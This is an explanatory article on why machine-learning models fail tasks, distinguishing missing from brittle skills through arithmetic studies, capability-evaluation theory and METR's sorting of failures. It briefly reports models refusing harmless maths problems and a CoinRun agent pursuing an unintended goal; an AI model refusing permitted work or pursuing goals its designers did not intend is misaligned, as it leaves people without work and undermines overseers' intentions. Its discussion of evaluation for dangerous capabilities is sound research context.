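# Missing skills and brittle skills: diagnosing why machine-learning models fail at tasks

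## Two reasons why a trained model fails a task

A machine-learning model may fail a task because training never gave it the skill, or because it learned the skill in a form that stops working when the inputs look different. Models learn skills from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To teach a model addition, a developer shows it sums with their answers while a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match. Nobody writes down the rule, so nobody can look up which one the model learned, and the two kinds of failure can produce identical test scores.

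A model trained on decimal sums of up to three digits may fail at both six-digit sums and sums in base 16. Failure at six digits suggests that the model has the skill only in a brittle form, because three-digit sums already contain every step of the schoolbook method. At any length, one adds two digits and any carry, writes one digit, and passes the carry to the left. Base 16 uses the letters A to F for ten to fifteen and carries at sixteen, so 5 + 8 gives D. Neither that fact nor the symbol D appears in decimal sums, so failure in base 16 suggests a skill the model never had.

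Real models behave like this. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained versions of a small transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. One version, trained on one-digit and three-digit sums, could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers. Another was trained on sums of up to three digits with every step written out. Given 8465 + 3541, it dropped one digit from each number, worked correctly through 846 + 351 and answered 1197. Even when given all the intermediate steps, it answered 1206 instead of 12006. The researchers concluded that such models learn "a mapping function constrained to trained digit lengths".

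### What can change between training and testing

The training distribution is the range of inputs and answers that a model sees in training, with their frequencies. The test distribution is the equivalent for the cases someone tries later, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, split that difference into two parts:

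I(xy; t) = I(x; t) + I(y; t | x)

Here x is the input, y is the right answer, and t marks whether a case is used for training or testing. The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits one quantity carries about another. The term I(x; t) measures covariate shift, in which the inputs change, and I(y; t | x) measures concept shift, in which the right answer to the same input changes.

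Six-digit sums are a covariate shift, because the inputs are new but the rule is the same. Base 16 is a concept shift if the prompt doesn't state the base, since the correct answer to "25 + 38" changes from 63 to 5D. If the prompt does state the base, the input text has changed too, so strictly speaking this is a covariate shift to inputs that were absent from training. Some sums have the same answer in both bases, such as 12 + 13 = 25, so a model that can only do decimal arithmetic will still score above zero on a base-16 test.

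Federici and colleagues prove that a model's training error and test error add up to at least I(y; t | x) / (1 − α), where α is the smaller of the two shares into which t divides the cases. If concept shift is above zero, then, a model that fits its training answers perfectly must make errors on the test, and more data of the old kind cannot help. Covariate shift sets no such minimum, but it doesn't guarantee low test error either. For inputs that had zero probability in training, the model's performance depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preferences among rules that fit the data equally well.

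Three-digit sums are compatible with the general rule for addition. *ALTA* (2024) describes an addition program that compiles into the weights of a transformer. Even with only the parts that sums of up to three digits use, the program still adds numbers of any length. Transformers that learn from examples mostly learn a narrower rule.

A language model's training distribution builds up in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word across a huge body of text, and an optimizer adjusts the weights after each prediction. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes workers who provide such scores by picking the best of several responses. Examples placed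 in the prompt can change what the model does on that occasion, but they don't change its weights, so they count here as a condition of the test.

### Missing and brittle skills

Applying the distinction requires a class of tasks, a rule that gives their right answers, and a standard of reliability, such as 95% of answers exactly right. A *missing skill* is one that the model did not acquire in training. The model falls short of the standard under any test conditions, even with different prompt wording, worked examples or a reasonable number of attempts. A *brittle skill* meets the standard on some inputs but not on others to which the same rule applies. Both definitions concern competence, the model's underlying ability, which a tester can only infer from performance on particular occasions.

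Whether a failure counts as a missing skill or a brittle one depends on how broadly the task is defined. A model that can add only numbers of up to three digits lacks the skill of six-digit addition, but it also has a brittle skill of addition in general. The failure counts as brittle if the same rule covers both the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. This one does, because the schoolbook method of addition is the same for numbers of any length.

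*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) instead separates outright poor performance from performance that looks adequate but turns out to be unstable. It divides poor performance into fundamental failures, which come from the model's design and appear across many tasks, and limitations in a particular domain. Unstable performance is close to brittle skill. But neither category of poor performance shows whether the training data ever contained the skill, which a developer needs to know when deciding on new data.

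Crossing what the data contained with what the model learned gives five outcomes.

| In the training data? | What the model learned | Verdict | Example from arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Learned robustly | Skill | New sums come out right, however one writes them |
| Present | Learned in brittle form | Brittle skill | Right on 49+07, wrong on 049+007 |
| Present | Not learned | Missing skill | Wrong even on the sums used in training |
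| Absent | Not acquired | Missing skill | Base-16 sums after purely decimal training |
| Absent | Acquired by generalisation | Skill | Sums of thousands of digits after training on three |

The zero-padded sums come from *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026), where "OOD" means out of distribution. Shintani trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Column addition has only 200 possible local steps, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry, and this training set contains all of them. The model got 92% of the sums right. With an extra zero in front of each number, its accuracy on the same sums fell to 0.08%, a drop that missing steps cannot explain. A variant without any information about digit position got only 9% of its training sums right, so it lacked the skill even though the data were present.

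*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives an extreme example of generalisation to cases absent from training. The learner is a small controller that moves over a grid, reading and writing one cell at a time. It was trained on 250 traces of an expert program adding decimal numbers of at most three digits. The traces recorded what the expert read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. The trained controller added numbers correctly up to 5,000 digits, the longest tested. This makes sense because a controller that reads one cell at a time encounters nothing at digit 5,000 that it did not encounter at digit three. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, learners trained on equally short numbers failed at four digits, which shows how much generalisation depends on the learner and the form of its examples.

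### Coverage and brittleness come in degrees

A skill can also be partly learned. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models of that year two-digit sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Accuracy fell well below the base-10 level, in some cases from near-perfect to near zero. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10, probably because bases 8 and 16 are more common in text. Training data can also contain too few examples of some cases by accident. When Lee and colleagues drew training sums at random from the numbers up to 999, each sum had only about a 0.01% chance of being a one-digit case, and the model did relatively poorly even on two-digit sums.

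Brittleness varies just as widely. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) lists how far different methods had extended addition beyond the trained length: from 8 digits to 9 in one case, from 40 to 65 in another, and from 4 to 26 in a third. The set-ups differ, so these results are not directly comparable. A skill can also fail for reasons other than length. The Neural GPU, an older network design, got more than 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond its training, but *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) reports that it consistently failed when a carry had to run through many columns. Most of the decimal models became unreliable after six carries in a row. Random sums almost never contain such a chain, so the high score on them did not reveal the weakness.

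### What depends on the diagnosis

Adding the kind of example a model fails on is the obvious remedy when the training data contain none, as with base-16 sums, but it can work poorly for a brittle skill. When Shintani added the three-digit layout to the training data, the model's accuracy on the padded sums rose from 0.08% to 44%, but its accuracy in the original layout fell to 59%, and its accuracy on genuine three-digit sums stayed at zero. In a follow-up experiment, Shintani gave one model extra copies of familiar sums and another the same number of examples aimed at its errors with carries. The copies changed almost nothing, while the targeted examples raised accuracy on genuine three-digit sums from roughly zero to between 2.5% and 4.5%. This gain is small, but it shows that the improvement came from the content of the added examples rather than their number. More varied training data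 can help much more in other settings. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a model of a different design that multiplied with the help of a tool performed steadily up to 1,000 digits when its training range for one of the two numbers widened to 20 digits.

Sometimes a different training method is the better choice. Papazov and colleagues cite E. M. Gold's 1967 theorem that no algorithm can identify every computable function from input-output pairs alone, however many it is given. Providing more answers is therefore not a general way to identify a rule, although the theorem doesn't rule out learning addition from answers. This is why they train their learner on traces of the procedure.

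The two kinds of failure also differ in how they can be forecast. Whether the next model will gain a missing skill depends largely on its training data, which its developer can inspect. For a brittle skill, even a full inventory of the data may not be enough. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits, with the digits reversed and labelled to make matching easier. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, but accuracy on longer sums varied widely between runs. The runs differed only in their random starting weights. All ten saw the same data in the same order, reached a training error close to zero and were perfect at the trained lengths, so a forecaster could not have identified the best run from the usual training measurements.

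The difference between missing and brittle skills also limits what a safety test can establish. Developers test new models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers. If a model fails because the skill is missing, it will keep failing until someone trains the skill in. If the skill is brittle, the model may succeed with another wording or a few more attempts. Results from arithmetic show how similar the two can look. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a large set of problems. Every base-10 addition, up to ten digits, was solved in at least one attempt. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model solved 8% of problems at the first attempt and 98% within 32. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, it solved none within 32 attempts. A tester who stopped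 after one attempt would probably have concluded that the model could do neither task.

Liu and colleagues caution that zero successes in a finite number of attempts cannot establish a permanent limit. Results also depend on the prompt. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds that the accuracy of small reasoning models on mathematics varies by up to 20% with the opening words of their reasoning. Wu and colleagues put up to 16 worked examples into GPT-4's prompt, which narrowed but did not close the gap between base 10 and the other bases. They think a better prompt is unlikely to close it completely, but accept that nobody can rule this out.

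So a failed test shows only that the model did not do the task with these prompts, in this many attempts and without further training. Further training can change the result. Davinci, the largest of the GPT-3 models that Lee and colleagues tested, got 2% of sums right when the prompt contained no examples. After fine-tuning on 1,000 sums with the steps written out, it got 99.5%. A developer who lets customers fine-tune a model therefore needs to repeat the test after fine-tuning.

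## What it means for a model to have a skill

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence from performance in people. The terms also apply to machines, but using them requires explaining what it means for a machine to try something and fail.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished speakers' knowledge of their language (competence) from their use of it (performance). People who know a grammatical rule still break it when they are tired or lose track of a long sentence. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). A person and a machine may take the same test under different constraints, so a gap between their scores does not necessarily mean they differ in competence.

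*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without mentioning knowledge, because whether a machine knows anything is contentious. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, just as a student can pass an exam by copying the answers or panic and fail despite knowing the subject. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are quick to suspect something like copying when a language model passes a test, but slow to suspect anything like panic when it fails.

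The suspicion that a model is copying memorised answers is often justified. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes research which found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known dataset of causes and effects. High scores on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 can reason about causes.

Failure despite competence is harder to spot. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested whether a model can tell "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". They either showed the model both sentences and asked it to reply with the number of the better one, or measured which sentence it gave the higher probability. Measuring probabilities often produced better results, because stating a judgement about grammar requires more than being sensitive to grammar.

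Interference inside the network can also hide a skill. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network learned a general method for adding, but answers it had memorised earlier kept its test results poor until further training removed them.

Millière and Rathkopf call such obstacles auxiliary factors, meaning causes of failure outside the competence under test. People can disagree about what is auxiliary, as a dispute over analogies shows. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and, because the models' scores fell, concluded that the models had no general competence in analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models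 do badly unless they can run code.

For such cases, Millière and Rathkopf propose counting an obstacle as auxiliary if it arises in parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what each part of the network does. Without that knowledge, someone can excuse almost any failure by calling the difficult step an outside demand. For example, they could say that a model that loses track of carries can add but has a separate problem with carrying. Testers can prevent this by deciding before the test which steps belong to the skill, and carrying is plainly part of column addition.

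### Succeeding if it tries

"Ideal conditions" is vague, and *Position* (2025) argues that such vagueness makes scores hard to interpret, because nobody can tell which ability a higher score reflects. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer a more exact definition, which they reach by repairing a naive one. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try".

A model has a skill, such as addition, only if it succeeds reliably over many questions. One correct sum is not enough, because the model could have got it right by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every word fragment of its output at random, regardless of the question. This model has some chance of producing any answer, including the correct one, but nobody would credit it with any skill.

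A definition of skill also needs to allow for bad conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights, and they count everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing each next word, and any content filter. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adopt the same division in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* and include limits on queries and on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) among the background conditions. This gives a second definition, by which a model can add numbers if it does so reliably under at least one set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin suspect that most practitioners already think this way.

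The second definition still admits coincidences. Suppose a prompt instructs the model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin insert a condition. Writing M for the model and φ for the task, their analysis is:

A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across the task's questions, the model's output succeeds at the task whenever the best explanation of that output is that it aims at the task.

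"Trying" is shorthand for the clause that begins with "if", and it doesn't require the model to have intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose checking for it with two kinds of change to the input. The output should change when something that matters to the task changes, so replacing 23 with 24 in 23 + 34 should produce a new answer. It should stay the same if the change doesn't matter to the task, so "the sum of 23 and 34" should still give 57. The model that had instructions to answer 57 gives the same reply to 24 + 34, so it was not trying to add. A model that has instructions to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may also answer 57, but its answer will probably change when the question uses "plus" instead of the symbol.

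A model can pass both checks and still give wrong answers. If it answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the questions are phrased, its answers are failed attempts at addition and count against it. An evaluator who follows Harding and Sharadin's procedure runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that are not attempts, and looks for a set of conditions under which the remaining attempts reliably succeed.

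### One success in a hundred

Suppose a model gets one base-16 sum right out of a hundred. Whether it can do such sums depends on what happened in the other 99 cases. If it attempted them all, it is unreliable under those conditions and, unless it does better under others, it lacks the capability. If it refused all 99, it succeeded on its only attempt, which is little evidence. Harding and Sharadin advise against confident claims when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

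A hundred attempts leave the true success rate uncertain. If one succeeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sets two thresholds, one tiny and one much higher, on the chance that a model solves a given problem. Below the lower threshold, the problem is effectively impossible for the model, and above the higher one, the model solves it reliably. The gap between them keeps lucky guesses from counting as capability. A problem with a 1% success rate falls in this gap, where the paper places the frontier of the model's learning.

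How reliably a model must succeed to count as having a skill depends on the purpose. A 1% success rate is useless in a calculator, but someone using a model to break into a computer system may need only one success and can usually tell when an attempt has worked. Harding and Sharadin accept that for harmful capabilities, even a single situation in which the model succeeds may be a concern. A definition based on unlimited sampling would not require any reliability.

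Repeated attempts are a difficult case for Harding and Sharadin's analysis. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one right answer, which a checking program could then pick out. Their analysis treats the sampling method as a background condition, so the model now seems to have the capability, even though the result depends heavily on the checker. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating very elaborate surrounding software as part of a new model, so in this case the skill would belong to the model and checker together. They don't say how elaborate the software has to be.

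### One prompt that works

A model that succeeds only with a particular prompt more easily counts as having the skill, because the analysis requires just one suitable set of conditions. Under those conditions, the model must succeed across the task's questions, and its outputs must be attempts at the task. So a prompt that contains the answer doesn't help, because the model would only be repeating it.

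Prompts that teach are harder to classify. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) separates what a system has stored from assistance, which it defines as a change in the task input that reduces the work needed or improves performance within a fixed amount of work. A prompt that explains the digits and carrying rule of base 16 is assistance in this sense. If the model then adds correctly, it has combined its own ability to follow the explanation with facts about base 16 from the prompt. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the model can do base-16 addition, but a developer deciding what to include in the next round of training would still want to know that it needed the explanation.

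Prompts can help in two ways. Worked examples can show the model which task to attempt, so it attempts that task more often. Prompting the model to reason step by step makes each attempt more likely to succeed. If worked examples raise a score from near zero to near perfect, the model may have failed earlier because it wasn't attempting the right task.

The one-prompt model has the capability, but its skill may still be brittle, because it gets the same sums wrong when they are worded differently. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to state that limit explicitly. One claims that the model f matches the addition function g over a stated set of inputs A, or f|_A ≈ g, rather than that the model can add. For the models of Lee and colleagues, A might be sums of up to three digits. A skill is then brittle when A is smaller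 than the set of inputs to which the rule applies.

### Objections to the analysis

Read literally, the check for trying can classify a model with a brittle skill as not trying. Shintani's small transformer failed at familiar sums when the layout added a leading zero to each number. Because the zeros changed its answers when they shouldn't have, the check implies that the model wasn't trying to add in either layout, and the procedure discards its right answers along with its wrong ones. Harding and Sharadin restrict the check to changes that the model could meet in actual use, so the zeros don't count against it if nobody will ever give it padded numbers. If people will, the brittleness appears as too few attempts rather than a low success rate. An evaluator who uses the procedure should therefore publish how many outputs it discarded.

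Some tasks don't allow the check. In translation, nearly any change to the input sentence matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. Evaluators also can't use behaviour to distinguish between two ways of working that always give the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin concede both points and reply that evaluators may sometimes have to look inside the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes a definition based entirely on a model's internals, under which a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, even if the circuit is never active. That would include skills that never affect an answer. Evaluators may also find circuits that the model doesn't really use, because researchers can decode a feature from a network even when it contributes little to what the network does, as Millière and Rathkopf point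 out.

The most difficult case for any analysis based on trying is a model that cannot try. Safety training might be so effective that no prompt could make a model produce hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin doubt that this case has a definite answer, given how thin their notion of trying is, but they offer a repair. On the amended analysis, the model has the ability only if some action is practically available to it that would result in hate speech if it tried to perform that action. They suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces text that carries out the action. Perfect safety training would reduce that probability to zero and so remove the ability. Philosophers who work on human ability dispute whether this kind of repair succeeds.

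The analysis has fairly modest practical value for testers. It gives them a reason to separate failed attempts from outputs that were never attempts, and a method for doing this that they can write down in advance. It doesn't show whether a failed attempt comes from a missing skill or a brittle one.

### Failures that leave the skill in doubt

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed test item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause may be an unlucky sample, ambiguous wording or a scoring program that parsed the answer incorrectly. It recommends looking for a stable pattern across groups of similar items. This rules out one-off accidents, but some causes unrelated to skill also produce very stable patterns.

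A model can have the skill a task requires and still fail because it refuses to answer. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports a test in which biologists compared o1's answers to questions about creating biological threats with those of human experts. A version of o1 without the final safety training won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy. OpenAI gave no overall figure for the safety-trained versions because they consistently refused some groups of questions. Counting those refusals as errors would have made these versions seem to lack knowledge of biology. Models also refuse harmless tasks, including the mathematics problems of the Robust Reasoning Benchmark.

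A model can leave a skill unused without refusing anything. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examines whether models include events that break ordinary cause and effect, such as supernatural ones, when they write stories and solve problems. When explicitly asked for such events, three models produced them in 80% to 87% of trials. These 90 trials were an exploratory addition to the main study and were not preregistered, so they show only that the models can produce such events, not how often they would.

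Problems with answer format can look like a loss of skill. Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a programming task from one update to the next. The newer version laid out its code in a superficially different way that the scoring method could not handle.

The software around a model can make an even larger difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It builds the prompts, runs the tools, tracks progress and feeds results back to the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's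 own features for managing the model's context.

Most failures under the standard harness therefore did not show that the model lacked the skill. Which score to quote depends on the question. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, since the standard harness favours no company. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model under the conditions that suit it best, so they would use 99.9%. Anyone who thinks managing the record of past moves is part of playing the games would credit some of the 37-point difference to the harness.

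A budget that is too small has a similar effect. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental model called Huginn, which can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. In one test sentence, someone making mini lamps from glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few passes, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The weights and the sentence stayed the same. With ordinary reasoning models, the budget is usually a limit on tokens, and a run that hits the limit scores zero even if it was on course to succeed.

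Sometimes the test itself is wrong. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. In February 2026 OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers used to compare models. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore fail about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, despite writing correct code. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. So scores on this benchmark could be too low because the tests were incomplete and too high because models remembered the answers.

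A model can also use its skills well in pursuit of the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

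The agent collects few coins. But moving the coin makes little difference to where it runs, so by Harding and Sharadin's check it was not trying to get the coin. Training it on harder obstacles would not fix that, but adding levels with the coin in other places would, because they distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end. One could equally say the agent has a brittle skill of coin collecting, since the rule "get the coin" covers both kinds of level. Describing it as having the narrower skill of reaching the end is more useful to a developer because it identifies what to change.

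### How METR sorts failures

METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, has made the most detailed attempt to deal with these causes in practice. Under its March 2024 guidelines, evaluators should improve a model's set-up on practice tasks, run the real test, and then sort the remaining failures. "Spurious" failures have little to do with the model's underlying capability. A small amount of training data, a software change or a bug fix would remove them, and the same fix would work for almost any other task. Examples include refusals, instructions accidentally cut short by the software, and an agent submitting its answer unchecked despite having plenty of budget left. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept or trouble using information from earlier in the task, have no obvious fix.

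The guidelines also cover tradeoffs, where a fix for one kind of task might cause problems in another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but making it check less would hurt its performance on other tasks. Evaluators may repair a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They may try to fix real failures during practice, but must not try to fix any that occur in the final test.

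METR separates "real" failures from spurious ones by how easily someone could repair them, not by whether training supplied the skill. If a model fails because it doesn't know today's date, METR counts the failure as spurious even though the model lacks that fact, because one sentence in the prompt would fix it for every task. A real failure may come from a missing skill, a brittle one, or software that nobody has yet worked out how to build. METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses and acknowledges that it had not tested experimentally whether the kinds of failure behave as it expects.

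Separating spurious failures from real ones can change the result a great deal. In an evaluation that OpenAI summarises, METR tested an early version of o1 on tasks that required acting over many steps. With simple software, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. With slightly adapted software, which among other things let it choose between six options at each step, o1 beat that model and performed about as well as people given two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were likely spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR had no information about the tool formats used in o1's training.

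A METR staff member later cautioned, in a public comment, against assuming that the 70% of failures classed as spurious would soon disappear. METR's criteria for "spurious" are broad, and with earlier models only about half of the problems it classed that way could be fixed with a little effort. If a model fails 60 out of 100 tasks, 42 of those failures are likely to be spurious. If every repair led to a success, the model's score would rise from 40% to 82%. If only half of the repairs are easy, small fixes would raise it to about 61%.

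Because of uncertainty like this, METR reported in 2024 that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the capabilities of o1-preview, a model released earlier that year. OpenAI similarly presents its results for o1 as a lower bound, because more prompting, fine-tuning or different software might reveal more capabilities. The problem is not a lack of tasks, since METR's evaluation of GPT-4o, also in 2024, used 77 tasks in 30 families, which took people from a few minutes to several hours.

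In 2025 METR began to report its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A single figure is easier to compare over the years, but it still depends on which failures METR counts and how many tokens it allows. That year it gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a limit of 16 million tokens on its software tasks, compared with 2 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A METR staff member expected higher token limits to make little difference because agents' scores seemed to level off early, but accepted that this might be out of date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks, so a model's horizon at that level may depend more on the shortage of long tasks than on its skill.

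### The order in which to rule these causes out

It makes sense to begin with faults that would invalidate every later check and leave the most laborious checks until last.

1. Check the test item. Someone should solve it independently and confirm that the scoring accepts other correct solutions. If the item is faulty, nothing that the model does on it is informative.
2. Read the full record of the run and score the answer by hand. This costs little and exposes crashes, shortened instructions and answers in an unexpected format.
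3. Try another harness and raise the budget until the score stops improving. These changes can turn a run that broke off into a complete attempt, so they should come before any judgement about whether the model was trying.
4. Look for refusals and half-finished work. If a version without safety training exists, run the same items on it, bearing in mind that its training differs in other ways too.
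5. Change the input to find out what the model's output aims at. Moving the coin in CoinRun is a check of this kind, and so is replacing 23 with 24.

The remaining failures are failed attempts at the right task, and for these it is worth asking whether the skill is missing or brittle. Successes need the same scrutiny, although METR deliberately treats them more gently. It tells evaluators never to lower a total score through their choices about which runs to exclude or repeat, and to collect specific evidence of memorisation before excluding a task on which a model did well. This bias is reasonable when the danger is underestimating a model, but a developer choosing training data is misled as much by a success that came from memorisation as by a failure that came from a bug.

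## Skills missing from the training data

After ruling out causes such as refusals and faulty scoring, a developer can check whether the training data explains a model's failure. A skill can be missing from the data in several ways, and adding more examples of the usual kind fixes only some of these gaps.

### How a skill can be absent

Training data may contain no examples of a skill, as with base-16 sums in a purely decimal training set, or too few for training to have much effect. For instance, Lee and colleagues' random sums included hardly any one-digit cases. In experiments where researchers controlled every training example, some combined skills appeared only after a minimum amount of exposure.

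Training examples can also be plentiful but lack the information a task requires. The most familiar case is the cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode gave its cutoff as April 2024, because it ran on a much older model than the text version. That model could learn who won the American election that November from a document in the prompt, but not from any amount of text written before the cutoff.

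Spelling is a less obvious example, because a language model reads tokens instead of letters. The program that produces the tokens might split "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry" and give the model only an identification number for each. The model could therefore train on millions of sentences about strawberries without learning how many times the word contains the letter r. It has to learn the spelling elsewhere, such as from text that spells words out. For a while, leading models were notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", an example that the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026). He thinks developers have since patched it. A tester can find out whether a model lacks the spelling or the ability to count by putting spaces between the letters. If the model then counts correctly, it lacked only the spelling.

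Designers can also exclude a kind of case by assuming that it won't arise. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported the following year that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict her path correctly. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the software was not designed to allow for pedestrians who do that. It concluded that the crash probably happened because the human safety operator was looking at her phone instead of watching the road.

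The NTSB's finding concerns the design of the software, not the number of training examples. More footage of people crossing mid-block might have helped little while the rest of the system still associated pedestrians with crosswalks. Gaps of this kind are hard for a system's own developers to find. A developer who checks the data against a list of expected situations will miss whatever the list omits, and the same people may well have written both the list and the software.

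Developers also leave out skills that they don't consider useful enough to be worth the effort. Karpathy suspects that AI companies could automatically score many of the tasks they have skipped for this reason, and so could train models on them with reinforcement learning.

### What rarity costs

The classic measurements of rarity in training data concern facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took trivia questions and used name-recognition software to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The models then answered from memory, with four worked examples in the prompt. The largest, BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when about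 10 documents matched and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

Statisticians call a relationship of this kind log-linear:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of matching documents, a is a constant, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in n. BLOOM gained about 30 percentage points between 10 and 10,000 documents, a range of three tenfold increases, so b is about 10 points. Going from 1,000 documents to 10,000 helps as much as going from 10 to 100, but takes a hundred times as many new documents.

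Rare questions don't seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. It was also not enough for Dante or Florence to be famous separately. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either name alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

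The most persuasive evidence comes from retraining. Kandpal and colleagues chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every matching document from C4, a public corpus, and trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on what remained. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that had originally had many matching documents. The difference was small on questions with few matching documents, because the full-corpus model already did poorly on them. The deletions removed about 30% of C4 and shortened training accordingly, which may explain a little of the drop in performance.

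These counts are rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. They also discarded every question with no matching document, because the name-recognition software had probably made a mistake. The study therefore measures the effect of rarity but not of complete absence.

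Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size. If the trend held, a model would need 10¹⁸ weights to reach human-level accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, according to one part of the paper, though another part mentions 10¹⁵. The extrapolation is too long for either figure to be a reliable forecast. Putting the right Wikipedia paragraph into the prompt worked far better than using a larger model, especially for the rarest facts. So these models could find an answer in a text but lacked the fact itself.

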